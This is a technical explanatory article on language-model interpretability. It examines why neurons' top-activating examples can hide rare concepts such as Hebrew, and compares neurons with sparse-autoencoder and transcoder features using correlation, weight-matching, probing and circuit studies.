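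Pythia, a family of open language models, provides a real example of shared neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to the same words in other combinations. Only one word pair can end at a given token, so the pairs are mutually exclusive, as required. For "social security", they found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase and mostly ignore its two words when they appear separately. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated inputs, some of which may activate it more strongly than "social security" does. But adding the three activations together separated the phrase almost completely from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

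The sum works because an input that strongly activates one of the three neurons need not activate the other two. Three neurons were enough here, far fewer than the 64 in the calculation. This case demonstrates the mechanism, but "social security" could still appear in some neuron's top examples, because Gurnee and colleagues did not search them all for the phrase. Mutually exclusive concepts also don't always share neurons. The same study found a neuron in Pythia that responds to French and little else.

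### Comparison with the Arabic feature

The published coefficients of the Arabic feature allow a partial check of the calculation. Its 27 sizeable coefficients are less even in size than those in the calculation. The three largest in magnitude are negative, so we would not expect Arabic in the top examples of the three neurons with the most weight.

That leaves up to 24 other neurons with sizeable coefficients, and the feature presumably raises the activations of many of them. If no other concepts competed for places in these neurons' lists, the lists should contain far more Arabic than random text does. But the search of all 512 lists found one Arabic example, where about 13 would be expected by chance. Spreading the feature across neurons can't explain a count below chance, so other concepts must be filling these lists, unless nearly all the coefficients that matter are negative. The available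 evidence on individual neurons also points to competition. Neuron 489 responds mainly to other languages, and the one neuron with an Arabic example has English text in almost all the other places on its list.

This is indirect evidence, because Bricken and colleagues do not say what the 27 neurons' top examples contain or how much those neurons vary on other text. Their online visualisation includes the neurons as well as the features, so someone could look this up.

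### The length of the list and the choice of text

Twenty examples is a convention, and many studies use fewer. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that most work on automatic descriptions builds on OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to label neurons. The descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, follow the same procedure. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) recreated some of these descriptions by giving the describing model only the top five sentences. In the calculation without a competitor, cutting the list from twenty to five reduces the expected number of Hebrew tokens from 1.4 to about 0.5.

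A longer list helps, but it has to be very long if another concept activates the neuron much more strongly. If court judgments raise the neuron's activation by five standard deviations, the list would need about 6,100 entries to be expected to include one Hebrew token. Nobody reads that many, so some newer methods sample from a wider range of activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) draws 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them by similarity into five groups, and has a language model describe each group. In GPT-2 XL, this method found several concepts for a neuron that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

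Even this might not reveal Hebrew. In the example with court judgments, a sample of 1,000 tokens from the top 1% would include about nine Hebrew tokens, probably too few to form one of the five groups. *NeuronScope* (2026) also produces several meanings per neuron, by splitting a first broad description into parts and refining them against the neuron's activations. It bases the first description on examples with high activations, so it is not obvious how a concept absent from those examples would be found.

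The choice of text matters as much as the length of the list. PRISM's experiments used the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages, where a Hebrew concept would almost never appear however many excerpts one took. Adding more Hebrew is not always enough. In the calculation, when Hebrew's share of the text rises from 0.1% to 10%, court judgments still keep it out of almost every list, with an expected 3 Hebrew tokens in a million lists. Removing the court judgments brings the expected number back to 1.4 per list.

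A larger sample can also add examples that displace the old ones from a neuron's top list. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to many different short phrases. They first ran 300 million tokens from the Pile's test set through the model, then 10 billion from its training set. In the larger sample, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples came from German words starting with "Schönhe". These words are so rare that a smaller sample may contain few or none of them.

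One possible safeguard is to use varied text and check where the top examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that predict a specific next token. The top examples in each set came from at least two of the Pile's component collections, which makes a shared pattern less likely to be a quirk of one kind of text. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron might reach its maximum in only one context, and it leaves activations below the maximum to future work.

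### How top examples mislead readers

Researchers had noticed the problem before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each source, they looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron.

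Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Each list alone would have suggested a clear label, but the three labels would have been different.

The team then had annotators look for patterns in the lists of 25 randomly chosen neurons, with two people judging each list. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists, compared with 14% for sets of ten random sentences. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. A clear pattern in one list was therefore poor evidence that the neuron represented only that concept.

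Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from source to source. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within each region, so the cluster furthest along the direction tends to fill the list of top examples and make it look coherent. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per list, and another found 1.6.

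They also found that a few unusual sentences appeared on many lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the places. As in the calculation, some inputs crowd out others, but here the same few do so in many neurons at once. This doesn't fully explain the illusion, which remained when the team left out the most atypical 10% of sentences.

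The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final residual stream, read at a marker that opens each sentence, not MLP neurons. Random directions did just as well as these coordinates, with patterns in 82% of their lists of top examples. The study is therefore better evidence about the method of reading top examples than about neurons. It shows that the method can produce a convincing label for a direction that nobody had reason to think meaningful.

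Later, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured how much the output changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that most activated a neuron accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Each of the top 15 images mattered about nine times as much as an average one, but there are too few strong activations to account for most of what a neuron does. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images would not show that it responds to the animals.

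Haider and colleagues found something similar in Llama's hidden states. In news articles labelled by subject, one neuron's activations for science and technology clustered in a middle range. Articles near the top of that range mixed technology with business, for example by covering subscription plans for wireless internet. To test whether the ranges mattered, the researchers tried to remove a concept by changing a neuron only when its activation fell within that concept's range. In Llama, this did up to 14 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off. The researchers chose the concepts in advance and studied neurons that responded strongly to them, so the result doesn't show how often a concept is missing from a neuron's top examples.

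The usual way of checking a neuron's label can repeat the original mistake of relying on top examples. Raters who see only those examples can confirm that the label fits them, but not that it fits weaker activations or that the neuron responds whenever the concept appears. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for checking labels this way and instead compares a label with the neuron's activations over all inputs. Bricken and colleagues thought their own earlier work had relied too much on top examples. When they rated neurons and features in 2023, they divided each one's activations into 11 evenly spaced levels and sampled from all of them.

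Labels can also be a poor guide to what neurons do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's descriptions of neurons to choose which ones to change in order to alter a model's behaviour. On most tasks, changing those neurons had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. This may be partly because the descriptions were based only on top examples, but the test cannot separate that from other faults in the descriptions.

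Whether a feature is visible depends on the method used to look for it. The Hebrew feature is missed when each neuron's twenty highest activations are read separately, in one sample of text. A different sample, a longer list or a weighted sum of neurons might reveal it, and so might starting with Hebrew text and checking which neurons respond.

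## How many features lack a matching neuron

Four hand-picked features could all lack a matching neuron even if most features have one. To find out how common unmatched features are, researchers have compared whole dictionaries of features, or samples from them, with the model's neurons. Some compared weights and others activations, so their percentages measure different things. All of the percentages concern the loose sense of "invisible", in which no neuron closely matches the feature.

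### How many neurons a feature's direction uses

Soon after the 2023 experiment, Neel Nanda repeated it on another small network and published the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. The network has one layer with 2,048 neurons and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. It uses GELU instead of ReLU, a smoother function that lets small negative values through. Nanda's SAE had 16,384 features, or eight per neuron, the same ratio as in A/1.

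For each feature, he squared the 2,048 entries of its decoder direction and calculated what share of the total came from the largest entry and from the next nine. If the largest entry supplied more than 35% and the next nine less than 10%, he counted the feature as essentially one neuron. If the ten largest together supplied less than 35%, he called it dense. He treated the rest as combinations of roughly two to ten neurons.

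About 3.9% of the features used one neuron, 4.0% used a small group, and the other 92.1% were dense, meaning they used many neurons. This surprised Nanda, who had expected many features to use only a few.

The cut-offs are rough, but they lean towards matching features to single neurons. In a direction of length one, an entry of about 0.59 supplies 35% of the squared length, so a feature can count as one neuron even though other neurons supply most of it. "Dense" covers a wide range, including features spread evenly over as few as 29 neurons, because the ten largest entries then supply only 10/29 of the total, or 34%.

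The percentages also leave out the features active on fewer than one token in 10,000, which make up about 60% of the dictionary. Nanda had good reason to exclude them, because he could not interpret the ones he looked at and nearly all of them had the same encoder direction. But this cutoff also excludes any genuine features for very rare concepts, and many features in A/1 are rare enough to fall below it. During training he also reset every feature active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which he acknowledged kept the SAE from learning truly rare features.

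### Dense features still favour some neurons

If features had nothing to do with individual neurons, their directions would look random. Nanda tested this with kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For a feature with n weights w_j and an average weight w̄, the excess kurtosis is

K = [(1/n) Σ (w_j − w̄)⁴] / [(1/n) Σ (w_j − w̄)²]² − 3

The fourth power makes large weights count far more than small ones. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. The weights of a random direction are close to normal, as are those of any feature after a random rotation of the axes. A feature that is exactly one of 2,048 neurons has a kurtosis of about 2,040. Nanda's values went up to 1,700, and almost all the features stood out from the random baseline. He concluded that the neurons' axes are still privileged.

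A feature can be dense and still have a high kurtosis. Suppose the earlier example, a feature with equal weights on 64 neurons, were in this layer and half of its weights were negative. Its ten largest weights would supply 10/64 of the total, or 16%, so it would be dense by Nanda's rule. In a random direction, the ten largest would supply only about 5%. The example's kurtosis would be 2,048/64 − 3 = 29, which is high because only 64 of the layer's 2,048 neurons have any weight. Most features therefore favour some neurons over others, but their weight is spread over too many neurons for a handful to account for the feature.

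Nanda could not rule out that the true features are much sparser than the SAE's versions of them. Small errors add up over 2,048 weights. Suppose the true feature is a single neuron with a weight of 1, and the SAE adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.035 to every weight. The squared errors total about 2.5, so the neuron's share of the squared weights falls below 30% and the feature counts as dense. But its kurtosis would still be about 165, so checking both measures could reveal the mistake.

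Part of the spread may also not affect the network. The layer's second matrix turns 2,048 numbers into 512, so three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space cannot affect the output, and a significant part of each feature's direction lies in those dimensions. Nanda also reported a bug that let the directions drift away from length one, which may have affected his results.

Despite these doubts, other researchers soon treated dense features as the normal case. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) cited them as a reason to trace an MLP layer's computation with a different kind of dictionary, the transcoder. They argued that explaining a single SAE feature might require following an infeasible number of neurons.

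### Counting the neurons that are active with a feature

Logan Smith took a different approach earlier in 2023, in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. His main example was a feature that responds to the dollar signs that mark formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The feature came from an MLP layer of Pythia-70M with 2,048 neurons. Smith ran 500,000 tokens through the model, took the ten examples that activated the feature most, and counted the neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold on all ten.

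The result depended heavily on the threshold. Many neurons were above zero on all ten examples, but only three were above 0.5. Because neurons differ in their usual range, Smith also compared each neuron with its own distribution and found 60 that were in the top fifth of their activations on every example. If a neuron's activations on the ten examples were independent, the chance of this would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The examples resemble one another, so some of the 60 neurons may respond to punctuation or mathematics in general. But the feature is not a copy of one neuron.

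Smith checked that the method could recognise a feature that copies a neuron by applying it to a second dictionary, which seemed to have learned the neurons themselves. For the feature he examined there, the count fell to one neuron just above the same threshold, and only one of the feature's weights exceeded 0.04. For the LaTeX feature, he estimated between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred.

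A neuron's activation can be in the top fifth of its range and still be far from its maximum. In a sample of 500,000 tokens, the top twenty examples are the top 0.004%. All 60 neurons could respond to every LaTeX dollar sign without a dollar sign appearing among any neuron's top examples.

### Correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet

Both of these networks are tiny, but in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained an SAE with about a million features and calculated how strongly a random sample of them correlated with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, the best-correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The paper's 2026 version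 also gives the 82% figure.

This SAE reads the residual stream halfway through the model, whereas A/1 reads the activations inside an MLP layer. The stream's own coordinates have little meaning, and the team confirmed that the features did not correlate strongly with them either. The team compared the features with the neurons that write to the stream before the halfway point. A feature in the stream could be the output of one of these neurons. It could also combine the outputs of several MLP and attention layers, and then no single neuron would match it even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how many features are hidden within one layer, as the Hebrew feature is.

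In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben objected to the team's reading of the 0.3 correlation. When he simulated unrelated features and neurons, the highest correlation stayed below 0.02, so 0.3 struck him as remarkably high. He asked whether anyone could find a simple random process that produces such a correlation without giving individual neurons a large weight.

Huben is right that chance alone would produce only small correlations. Over 100,000 tokens, the number he used as an example, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. He assumed 240,000 neurons, although the dimensions he guessed for the model multiply to about 2.3 million. With either number of neurons, the highest correlation expected by chance is roughly 0.015.

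But a correlation can be far above chance without indicating a match, and Huben granted that these correlations were not strong in absolute terms. At a correlation of 0.3, the feature accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the variation in the neuron's activation. Such a weak correlation also suggests an answer to his question. If a neuron's activation is the sum of eleven independent features that are equally common and equally strong, its correlation with each of them is 1/√11, or 0.30. The neuron matches no single feature, and each feature can correlate this weakly with many such neurons.

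Huben also thought the correlations were often near 0.3, but 0.3 is only the upper limit for the 82%. Many could be much lower, like the 0.1 for the Hebrew feature in A/1. One of his co-authors pointed in the comments to the other 18%, the features whose best-matching neuron has a correlation above 0.3. The co-author expected some features like this, because some neurons have one clear meaning and an SAE should find those too.

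### What a low correlation rules out

A simple model makes it possible to calculate how strongly a neuron must respond to reach a given correlation. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for a fraction p of all tokens. While it is off, the neuron's activation varies with a standard deviation of 1. While it is on, the activation varies by the same amount but is higher by δ on average. The feature's variance is then p(1 − p), the neuron's variance is 1 + δ²p(1 − p), and their covariance is δp(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

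r = δ√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + δ²p(1 − p))

| Feature is on for | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 10 | δ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 token in 100 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

If a feature is on for one token in a thousand, a neuron that jumps by ten standard deviations whenever the feature is on has a correlation of only 0.30 with it. The neuron varies much less on each of the other 999 tokens, but together they account for most of its variance.

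The features in Sonnet are active even less often. On an average token, fewer than 300 of the roughly one million features are active, so the average feature is active on fewer than three tokens in 10,000. At that frequency, a neuron's activation would have to rise by about 19 standard deviations when the feature is active to reach a correlation of 0.3 with it.

As with the Hebrew feature, a low correlation rules out a dedicated neuron but not one that responds strongly to the concept. The concept may still appear in the neuron's top examples. If the neuron's other activity follows a bell curve and the concept raises its activation by ten standard deviations, all twenty top examples would contain the concept. A reader would then name the neuron after the concept, even though the correlation is 0.30.

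The 82% figure alone does not rule out this possibility. Templeton and colleagues found better evidence against it when they looked at what the best-matching neurons respond to and saw almost no resemblance to the features, although they checked fewer of them this way.

### Matching neurons by their weights

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) avoided the problem with correlations by comparing weights. It examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each of its features has an encoder direction, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. Each MLP neuron has an analogous pair of directions.

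The researchers called a feature a neuron feature if both of its directions were close to those of the same neuron. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and set the threshold at 0.6 or 0.7. Neurons in these models can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, so the researchers treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

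In the Gemma family, neuron features made up 3.6% of the dictionaries for the smallest model and 17.7% for the largest. In the late layers, they made up 5.9% for the smallest and 37.1% for the largest. Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features on average, so their share of feature activations in the late layers was much higher, at 57.9% in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. They were much less prominent in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rose from near zero in the first layers to over half by the middle of the model.

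Most features lack a matching neuron, but in late layers most feature activity comes from features that have one. The share of activity matters more for explaining what the model does on a typical token. Counting features is more useful for finding out whether the model represents a rare concept such as Hebrew, since a rare feature contributes little to the total activity.

The count depends on the size of the dictionary, however. The share of neuron features rises with model size because larger models have more neurons, while these dictionaries kept the same number of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

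| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 25% | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 10,200 | 16% | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 9% | 16.3% |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 5.5% | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 1% | 12.8% |

Over the same range, the share of neurons with at least one matching feature rose from 78% to 93% and then levelled off. The layer has only 20,480 units even when each neuron counts twice, so a much larger dictionary must consist mainly of duplicates or of features that match no neuron. The share of features with no matching neuron can therefore be 75% or 99% for the same layer, depending on the size of the dictionary. Nanda's 4% is likewise specific to a dictionary with eight features per neuron.

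The count also depends on how training begins. In another experiment on this layer, the researchers initialized the encoder directions of a 256,000-feature transcoder to neuron directions with a little noise added. After training, 92% of the features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. In some training setups, features that match no neuron barely move from their starting direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore concede that their weight-based definition is not robust. A feature might fail the test because it has kept part of its random starting direction, even though it is active on much the same text as a neuron.

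These percentages are for transcoders, and the researchers studied SAEs in less depth. They report a similar pattern in SAEs trained on an MLP layer's output, but think these SAEs may learn fewer neuron features. A/1 differed from both because its input was the activations inside the layer.

A feature without a matching neuron can involve just a few neurons. When Gemma 3 4B was prompted to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none was specific to red. Transcoder features in that layer combined two to four neurons, and some of these features responded specifically to red. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single prompt, but the result resembles Nanda's finding of small groups of neurons for 4% of his features.

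### The strict test

No one appears to have published a count of the features in a whole dictionary that are invisible in the strict sense, meaning that their concept is in no neuron's top examples. The closest result comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who tested 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For each phrase, they selected a neuron and a transcoder feature that separated the phrase well from other text, then looked at the context on which each was most active. In that context, the feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in close to 0%.

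The neurons were still good at detecting the phrases. Their average AUC was 0.988, which means that a random text containing the phrase scored higher than a random text without it 98.8% of the time. The neurons evidently respond to the phrase, but something else activates them more strongly, as expected from the earlier calculation with Hebrew and court judgments.

This check covers one top example of one selected neuron per phrase, so a phrase could still appear on another neuron's list. The strict test covers twenty examples of every neuron in the layer. The researchers also chose two-word phrases because dictionaries had already done better than neurons on them, so single neurons may reveal other concepts more often. The number of neurons also matters. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has far more neurons because it splits its MLP layers into many smaller networks. Its neurons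 matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

A full count for A/1 would take little computation, because the SAE itself can detect the features. One could run it on the 10,240 top examples of the 512 neurons and record which of the 3,636 features are not clearly active on any of them. Each result would also need to be compared with chance. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would be missing from 10,240 random tokens about 90% of the time, so its absence from the neurons' top examples would be very weak evidence that no neuron matches it.

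## What single neurons do reveal

Researchers who start from a known concept or behaviour, and then look for the neurons involved, have found more order in neurons than ratings of how easy they are to understand would suggest. Those ratings, which also cover features, support the view that neurons are the wrong unit for studying a language model. So do the findings that no neuron's top examples include Hebrew and that most features have no matching neuron.

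### Ratings of neurons and features

Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate features from A/1 and neurons from the same layer on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means that the annotator could not even guess what the neuron responded to. In an automated test, a language model judged which tokens each feature or neuron made more likely, based on a description of it. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

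The comparison came out the same way in a much larger model. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 of each and use them to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features on average. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier compared features in a small Pythia model with several baselines, including random directions and the residual stream's coordinates. Their features also scored higher, though the advantage shrank in later layers. This comparison is weaker evidence about neurons, because nobody expects the stream's coordinates to have clear meanings.

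*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests that the problem lies partly in how models are trained. It describes a model that allows only a limited number of neurons to be active at once. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most, then sorted 20 new examples into active and inactive ones. It was right 86.6% of the time, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. This implies that the ordinary model scored about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Of 20 neurons the researchers checked by hand, one responded to verbs of planning and another to the moral at the end of a story.

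The test sampled active examples in proportion to their strength, so weak activations rarely came up. A high score therefore does not prove that a neuron has only one meaning, and the result does not necessarily conflict with the 2023 finding that neurons stay polysemantic even when only one can fire at a time.

All these ratings depend on how well someone can work out a neuron's role from examples of its activity. A low score can mean that the neuron has no single role, or that its role is hard to infer from such examples.

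### Starting from the concept

A researcher can run Hebrew text through the model and record which neurons respond. This shows how a neuron behaves when the text is Hebrew, whereas browsing the neuron's top examples shows how much of its strongest activity comes from Hebrew.

A neuron can respond to most instances of a rare concept and still be active mostly on other tokens. Suppose Hebrew makes up one token in a thousand, and a neuron is active on 90% of Hebrew tokens and 5% of all others. In 1,000 tokens, the neuron is active on about 0.9 Hebrew tokens and 50 others, so Hebrew accounts for less than 2% of the tokens that activate it.

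Querying also works when the response is too weak to identify any single token. In the earlier calculation, Hebrew raised each of 64 neurons by one standard deviation of the noise. Averaging a neuron's activation over 100 independent Hebrew tokens shrinks the noise tenfold, so the same shift is now ten standard deviations of the averaged noise. Even among 512 neurons, chance would rarely produce a shift of more than about four. A hundred Hebrew tokens would therefore pick out all 64 neurons, including those where court judgments fill the top twenty. Neurons that Hebrew turns down would also stand out. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so a real test would need more text, but not much more.

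Gurnee and colleagues turned this kind of search into a systematic method called sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to k neurons. Setting k = 1 means searching for the single neuron that best separates text with the concept from text without it. The team applied the method to more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

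Single neurons did well on concepts that describe a whole passage, such as its language. Besides the French neuron already mentioned, the researchers found one for the programming language Go. The word "return" is a command in many programming languages, but this neuron is active on it only in Go code. To check whether the model uses such neurons, the researchers fixed them at zero. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest, with about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. A large model can therefore have a clear French neuron without depending much on it, presumably because other neurons do similar work.

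Larger models also had single neurons for some concepts that no single neuron represented in smaller ones, including many facts about people. A layer of 512 neurons may therefore be too small to have a neuron dedicated to Hebrew. But a larger model can also split up a concept that a single neuron represents in a smaller one. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, none of which covers the whole concept.

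A successful probe does not show that a neuron responds only to the concept. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) But paper titles accounted for fewer than half of all its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison tokens to lower the score. The French neuron is also active on French names in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues call the best neurons seemingly monosemantic but think this is extremely difficult to prove, because any of them might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

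A failed one-neuron probe is ambiguous too. If three neurons together detect a concept that none of them detects alone, the model may be using superposition, or the concept may be a combination of simpler ones. For example, a model could recognise a living female footballer by combining a neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Each neuron could have a clear meaning, yet none would represent the combination by itself.

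### Neurons for particular languages

Several studies have searched larger models specifically for neurons that respond to one language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, it first measures the fraction p_k of tokens in language k on which the neuron is active. Dividing these fractions by their sum gives shares q_k that add up to 1, and the neuron's score is their entropy:

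H = −Σ q_k ln q_k

The score is low when one or two languages account for most of the sum. With five languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them scores ln 5, or 1.61. The score is 0.53 for a neuron that is active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other four languages. Researchers exclude neurons that are seldom active in any language, then keep the small percentage with the lowest scores (*Language Arithmetics*, 2025).

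LAPE avoids two of the problems with top examples. It measures the fraction of each language's tokens that activate a neuron, so it doesn't matter how rare the language is in ordinary text. It also counts how often a neuron is active, not how strongly, so a concept that activates the neuron strongly cannot crowd out one that activates it weakly.

Tang and colleagues found that switching off the neurons selected for a language markedly damaged the model's ability to understand and produce that language. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) ranks neurons by how well their activity identifies a language and keeps those at both ends, reasoning that a neuron can be closely tied to a language by being less active on text in that language.

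Less common languages also have language-specific neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports more of these neurons for Persian and Danish than for English across four models, mostly in the upper layers. Persian uses the Arabic script, but a neuron for Persian does not necessarily respond to other text in that script.

The counts mean little, because researchers decide in advance what share of the neurons to keep. The culture study, for instance, aimed for 1%. Researchers need a further test, such as switching the selected neurons off, to tell whether they matter for their language, and the test does not always show that they do. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English. For languages such as C# and Java, which resemble several others, it was hard to find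 neurons whose removal hurt one language more than the rest. In CodeLlama 7B, one of the models studied, only English had neurons that clearly affected their own language more than the others.

"Language-specific" also has a narrow meaning here, because LAPE compares only the languages in the test. A polysemantic neuron that responded to both Hebrew and DNA sequences could count as a Hebrew neuron if the test contained no DNA. Conversely, a neuron that responds to a mixture of languages, like number 489 in the small model, might score too high to be selected even if it responded to every Hebrew token.

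### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Researchers can also start with something the model does and look for the neurons responsible. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should prefer "has". The benchmark they used contains four sentence patterns like this one. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons and 40 other pairs to test the selection. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

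Earlier studies of this kind found that accounting for such a behaviour took far fewer SAE features than neurons. But they took their "neurons" from the output of the MLP layer, after the second matrix, where single coordinates have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix.

To select neurons, they estimated how much each one contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb, m, which is the logit of the correct form minus that of the wrong one. Let v be a neuron's activation on the original sentence and v′ its activation on the sentence with the other number. The basic estimate is

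attribution = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

The derivative ∂m/∂v measures how much m changes when the activation rises slightly. If the activation is 2.0 for the plural and 0.5 for the singular, and the derivative is 0.1, the neuron gets a score of 0.15. A neuron that responds strongly to the plural but has no effect on the verb gets zero, and so does one that affects the verb but is equally active on both sentences.

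The derivative at one point can be misleading because the model is not linear. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between v′ and v, which takes ten backward passes through the network in this set-up. The researchers got better results from relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for the sentence being analysed. *RelP* (2025), a parallel study, reports that the method also improves on integrated gradients for neurons in the small model Pythia-70M.

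RelP also corrects for the gated MLP layers of recent models, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6. But multiplying each number by the product's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. This would count the contribution twice, so RelP halves the total.

The team then kept the neurons with the highest scores as a "circuit" and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. They measured how much of the model's preference survived:

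faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from a model with every neuron set to its average activation. If the correct verb's logit exceeds the incorrect verb's by 4 in the intact model, by 0 in the averaged one and by 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the others intact. A value near zero means that little of the logit gap remains without the circuit.

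Using the activations instead of the outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but with RelP the difference disappeared. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the researchers conclude that around 100 are enough to control the behaviour. Experiments with two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, and a larger SAE did not make the circuits noticeably smaller.

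The circuit is only part of what produces the verb. Averaging the other neurons preserves what all the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The attention layers, which carry information from the subject to the verb, also kept working, because only MLP neurons were candidates for the circuit. The count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units.

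The comparison with SAEs also has gaps. The study does not compare neurons with a dictionary trained on the same activations, because the SAEs decomposed the MLP outputs, attention outputs or residual stream, whereas A/1 decomposed the activations inside the layer. Grammatical number is also one of the most common distinctions in text, so it makes sense for a model to devote neurons to it. Representing a rare concept such as Hebrew might take far more neurons than features.

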